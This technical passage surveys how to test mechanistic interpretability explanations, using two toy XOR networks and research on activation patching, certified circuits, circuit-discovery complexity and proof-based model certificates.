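- Network 1 has one hidden unit that fires when a + b > 0.5 ("a or b") and one that fires when a + b > 1.5 ("a and b"). Its output unit fires when the first minus the second is above 0.5.
- Network 2 has one hidden unit that fires when a − b > 0.5 ("a and not b") and one that fires when b − a > 0.5 ("b and not a"). Its output unit fires when their sum is above 0.5.

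Each program has 100% fidelity to both networks, although it describes the steps of only one.

The arithmetic formula is a third description, and a general recipe produces one like it for any network. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, examine this recipe, which splits a network's output into contributions from groups of inputs. The contribution of a group S is

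I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

where v(T) is the output when only the inputs in T are present. Here I(a) = 1, I(b) = 1 and I(a, b) = 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, which gives a + b − 2ab. The contributions always add up to the output, so an exact fit is no evidence that the network has learned these groups as concepts.

Li and Zhang therefore check four more things: whether a few groups account for most of the output, whether the same groups matter for other inputs, whether they matter in other networks trained on the same task, and whether each group consistently pushes the output towards one class. Most of their networks passed, with only about 20 to 80 groups noticeably affecting the output for a given input. This is good evidence of a stable pattern in the networks' behaviour. But v(T) is an output, so networks 1 and 2 would still get the same formula.

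### Removing a component

The simplest intervention is to remove a component by fixing its activation at zero or at its average value. This is how the two networks respond:

| Intervention | Answers for (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Network 1, "a or b" fixed at 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Network 1, "a or b" fixed at its average, 0.75 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Network 1, "a and b" fixed at 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
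| Network 2, "a and not b" fixed at 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |

If removing a component changes the network's answers, the network depends on that component for the tested inputs. But most components matter a little, so researchers need to compare the effect with that of removing the same number of randomly chosen components of the same kind.

The result also depends on the replacement value. Fixing "a or b" at 0 produces errors on two inputs, while fixing it at 0.75 produces one error on a different input. The unit only outputs 0 or 1, so the output unit never normally receives 0.75. In a large network, even zero can be far outside the usual range, and the damage may come from the unusual value rather than from the missing information.

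Removal can also miss components that matter. Suppose network 1 has a second copy of its "a and b" unit, which the output unit also subtracts. Removing either copy changes nothing, but removing both makes the network wrong for (1,1). Someone who removes one unit at a time would conclude that the network doesn't use "a and b". *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) describes this as a robustness problem, in which several circuits support a behaviour and one can take over when another fails. Detecting such backups requires removing components in groups.

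### Swapping activations between two inputs

In activation patching, the experimenter runs the network on one input, records an activation, and inserts it while the network processes another input. The experimenter uses the description being tested to predict the network's new output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions for which the prediction is correct.

Well-chosen inputs can distinguish network 1 from network 2. The test involves running each network on a = 0, b = 1, then copying its hidden activations, one at a time, into a run on a = 1, b = 0. In network 1, the hidden units have the same values for both inputs, so the answer stays at 1. In network 2, replacing the activation of "a and not b" turns that unit off while the other is also off, so the answer changes to 0, even though the correct answer for both inputs is 1.

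Other swaps are uninformative. When activations from the input a = 1, b = 0 are swapped into a run on a = 1, b = 1, each network has one hidden unit that changes the answer to 1 and one that has no effect. If only one description is tested, it can therefore score perfectly even though a rival description would too. Useful baselines are the rival's score and the effect of swapping components that are irrelevant according to the description.

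Passing the test shows that a component carries the information the description assigns to it, at least for the input pairs tested. But swaps can also create unnatural combinations of activations. Inserting the value of "b and not a" from the first input into the run on the second turns on both of network 2's hidden units, which no real input does.

*Position* (2026), a paper calling for researchers to disclose their assumptions, lists three assumptions behind activation patching: the chosen components cover every causal path, swapping activations does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and the measured output reflects the property of interest. In one of its examples, a 2023 experiment on GPT-2 small, Kevin Wang and colleagues patched attention heads to find out how the model identifies the recipient in sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". According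 to *Position*, Wang and colleagues did not state whether their circuit included all the causal paths.

### Substituting the description

A stricter test is to replace part of the network with the extracted description and run the rest as usual. If the output stays the same, the description supplies everything the rest of the network needs from that part on the tested inputs. The result must be compared with that of deleting the part, as with the attention heads that Hayes and colleagues replaced with programs. It can also be compared with the result of inserting a description of a different part.

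A program can replace part of a network without changing any answers, yet reach those answers through different steps. For example, if we replace all of network 2 with the program (a or b) and not (a and b), every answer stays correct, although network 2 never computes "a or b". To test the individual steps, we have to replace smaller parts or swap the activations between them.

### Circuits that fail just beyond the sample

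Researchers usually test a circuit by keeping its components, fixing all others at constant values, and comparing its outputs with the full network's on a sample of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) measured how well such circuits still match the full network on inputs close to the sample. They used small image networks and a verifier, a program that can prove bounds on a network's output for a continuous range of inputs. They joined each circuit and its network into one larger network with a shared input, then used the verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs.

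They found the circuits by removing one component at a time as long as the outputs stayed close enough. One version of the procedure checked this only on sampled inputs, and the other had the verifier prove it for all small changes to those inputs:

| Images | Sampled circuits that held for all small changes | Components, sampled / certified | Time, sampled / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.23 s / 50 min |
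| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.31 s / 10 min |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.11 s / 17 min |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 s / 3 min |

The certified circuits all held by construction, because the procedure never removes a component if the proof would fail without it. They needed only between one and three more components on average than the sampled circuits, which had therefore left out a few components that the network needs for inputs almost identical to the tested ones.

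Hadad and colleagues also varied the values of the components outside the circuit across the range they take on nearby inputs. Only 38% to 58% of the circuits found by setting these components to zero, and 33% to 63% of those found by setting them to averages, held across this range. A published circuit may therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of replacement value. The certificates cover only small neighbourhoods of the chosen images, and verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

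### Several explanations for one network

Hadad and colleagues give an example of a network in which several circuits pass a perfect test. It has six components, and it outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 | b |
| 2 and 3 | a |
| 4 and 5 | 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1 |
| 6 | 0 |

Components 2 and 3 cancel out, as do 4 and 5, so the network outputs b. Of the 64 possible subsets of components, 16 still output b for every input when we set the other components to 0. In five of these, we can't remove any components without changing the output for some input. One is component 1 alone. The other four each compute b from a copy of a and a component that records whether a and b differ. The test therefore accepts two different explanations, that the network copies b and that it reconstructs b.

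Removing any one of components 1 to 5 from the full network gives wrong answers. None of the five small circuits predicts this, because each leaves out at least three of these components as irrelevant. A circuit can therefore reproduce all of a network's answers and still wrongly predict the effects of interventions on it.

Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that this problem affects both main approaches to explaining a network's mechanism. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, summarize the result as a many-to-many relationship between circuits and algorithms. One approach is to find a circuit and then interpret it, but several circuits can fit the behaviour and one circuit can have several interpretations. The other is to start from an algorithm and look for it in the network, but different algorithms can reach an interchange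 intervention accuracy of 100%, and one algorithm can match several subspaces of the activations equally well.

Méloux and colleagues themselves discuss the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it is good enough for predicting or manipulating the network. This seems reasonable for an engineer who wants to correct one behaviour and can test the correction, but it is less helpful for an auditor who has to state what a network computes. For purposes like the auditor's, they discuss stricter criteria, including validation by several complementary tests.

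*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many failures in the field occur because more than one explanation fits. It recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, rather than an arbitrary one, and choosing tests that can distinguish between them. For the six-component network, this would mean reporting all five circuits, then removing components from the full network to see which predictions fail.

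The result also depends on how freely a researcher can translate activations into the variables of an algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) finds that, without limits on this translation, matching an algorithm to a network is uninformative. Network 1's input layer, for example, contains a and b, so an unrestricted translation could compute "a and not b" itself. The test would then find network 2's program in network 1's inputs, although no unit of network 1 computes that step. Limiting the translation to linear functions reduces this risk, but the test then misses any information the network stores in a nonlinear form.

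*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) suggests replacing vague requirements, such as that features be "semantically meaningful", with testable ones like sensitivity to interventions and stability across different kinds of data. It cites earlier findings that sparse autoencoder features did not always transfer when the data changed.

### When two interpretations are equivalent

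Sometimes it is enough to know that two networks work in the same way. Sun and Toneva define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all such networks, so they estimate equivalence with a procedure called Congruity:

1. Create a variant of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect how it solves the task.
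2. Check whether the hidden activations of network A are closer to those of its own variant than to those of network B. Two sets of activations are close if a linear transformation can turn one into the other.
3. Do the same for network B, and repeat the whole procedure n times.

If s is the number of times a network was closer to its own variant, then

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Each repetition contains two comparisons. If the networks are indistinguishable, each comparison is like a coin toss, so s/n is about 1 and congruity is close to 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0. This test would easily distinguish the hidden units of networks 1 and 2, because network 1's hidden units have the same values for (0,1) and (1,0), so no transformation of those values can recover network 2's.

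Sun and Toneva first tried the procedure on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that detect duplicates by counting, and generated 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so congruity also reflects how similar two algorithms are.

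They then compared language models on the task about John and Mary. Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one in the Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two pairs from different families scored higher than expected. If this result holds up, researchers could study Pythia 160M to learn how Pythia 2.8B solves the task. But the procedure relies on existing circuits to create the variants, and if a circuit leaves out something important, the variants may not share the original's interpretation. Researchers also can't tell from a high score what the shared interpretation is.

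### How hard it is to find a circuit

The search for a small circuit is difficult for the same kind of reason as the search for a short rule. Adolfi and colleagues analysed a range of such searches for multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks made up only of ordinary layers of units:

| Task | For a known input | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit of limited size that gives the network's answer | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
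| Find a limited number of units whose removal changes the answer | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a limited number of units to patch so that the answer becomes that of another input | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Check that removing any small group of units leaves the answer unchanged | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find a circuit that works, along with one unit it can't lose | Fast | Open |

A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, even when it is hard to find. Checking a circuit on one known input only requires running the circuit and the network once each. Checking it on all possible inputs requires ruling out every counterexample, which is why the first task moves up to the harder class Σ₂ᵖ. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a dataset often fail outside it.

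The search is still hard when restricted to shallow networks. If NP-complete problems have no fast solution, as most computer scientists assume, then no fast method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size.

The last task in the table is much easier because it allows superfluous units. If units are added one at a time, in any order, the circuit fails with none of them and works with all of them, so at some point adding a unit makes it work. A binary search finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million units. In the six-component network, it might return components 1, 2 and 3, a circuit that fails if component 3 is removed, even though component 1 alone would be enough.

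Adolfi and colleagues argue that common search methods, which remove one component at a time, are suited to finding circuits of this kind. This would explain why these methods often find circuits that are useful but neither minimal nor reliable on new inputs. Adding components can break a circuit, as adding component 2 to component 1 does in the example. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the test covers a suitable range of inputs and replacement values. Removing components one at a time then ends with a circuit from which nothing more can be removed without breaking it, though a smaller circuit may exist.

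Like the results for rules, these concern only the worst case, although Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far suggests that trained networks lack a structure that would make the search easy. Researchers can translate the NP-complete problems into logic puzzles that existing solvers handle well. They can also check for backups if they suspect only a few components, since 20 components have about a million subsets. The results mostly apply when the answer must match the network's exactly, and Adolfi and colleagues leave open how much easier the search becomes when a small difference in the output is acceptable.

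### Certificates for parts of a language model

A certificate is a checkable record of how closely an extracted part matches the original. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) produces certificates for the layers, or blocks, of a transformer. Each certificate records the largest error for any token on a set of prompts, the share of tokens with an error of at most 0.01, and the effect on the model's predictions. It also contains digital fingerprints of the files, so anyone can repeat the measurement on the same data.

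Andric certified blocks of GPT-2 small, TinyLlama 1.1B and Llama 3.2 3B, using only two prompts for GPT-2 and at most ten (251 tokens in all) for the others. On average, at least 94% of tokens in each TinyLlama block were within the error limit. The perplexity of a complete TinyLlama assembled from extracted blocks differed from the original's by only 0.00006.

The "extracted" blocks use the original weights, which makes this result less impressive than it sounds. Andric copied the weights into a simpler program, so the only errors come from differences in how the two programs do the calculation. The certificates show that the copy works, but they don't make the block easier to understand. The same format could be more useful for a description that actually simplifies a block.

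To bound the error of the whole model, Andric proves a theorem in Lean. Let εᵢ be the largest error of block i for any input, and let Lᵢ be its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the block can magnify a difference between two inputs. The final error is then at most

ε₀L₁L₂…Lₙ + ε₁L₂…Lₙ + … + εₙ

where n is the number of the last block. The theorem is exact, but it needs values for εᵢ that hold for all inputs, and the certificates only contain the largest errors on the tested prompts. Andric is clear that they are evidence for these prompts and not a guarantee for others.

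The resulting bounds are also far too loose to be useful. For five TinyLlama blocks, the estimated Lipschitz constants ranged from about 160,000 to 600,000. Passing block 15's error of 0.024 through block 20 alone would give a bound of about 12,000, while the largest error Andric measured in the assembled model was 2.13. Another experiment suggests that the constants greatly overstate how much the blocks magnify errors. Scaling the feed-forward output of block 15 to a third of its size changed that block's output by about 4.3 and the model's final activations by at most 42, so the six remaining blocks together magnified the difference only about tenfold.

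### Shorter proofs from better explanations

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses explanations to prove that a network reaches a certain accuracy. The networks are one-layer transformers without feed-forward steps, trained to find the largest number in a list.

The most direct proof is to run the network on every possible list. For lists of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, that takes 16,777,216 runs. Suppose the proposed description is that the network attends most to the largest number and then copies it. A program can check the first part by comparing the attention scores for all 4,096 pairs of numbers, and the second by testing the copying separately for each number. It must still account for the attention given to smaller numbers, but it doesn't have to try every list.

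A better explanation makes a shorter proof possible, and the proof also tests the explanation. If a network is right 99% of the time but the proof can guarantee only 60% accuracy, the explanation has left out something that matters. Unlike a sample of swaps, the guarantee covers every input in the task. However, a different explanation of the same weights might support an equally good proof.

The researchers found that more understanding led to shorter proofs, and that tighter bounds correlated with more faithful explanations. But they could not substantially shorten the part of the proof about how the attention head copies a number, and the proofs gave no new insights into the networks.

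The main obstacle to extending such proofs to larger models is small leftover errors that follow no pattern. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all push the output in the same direction. Twenty errors of 0.1 could then add up to 2, whereas errors with random signs would typically add up to about 0.45. The researchers suggest estimating the typical case instead, which would give more realistic bounds but not a strict proof.
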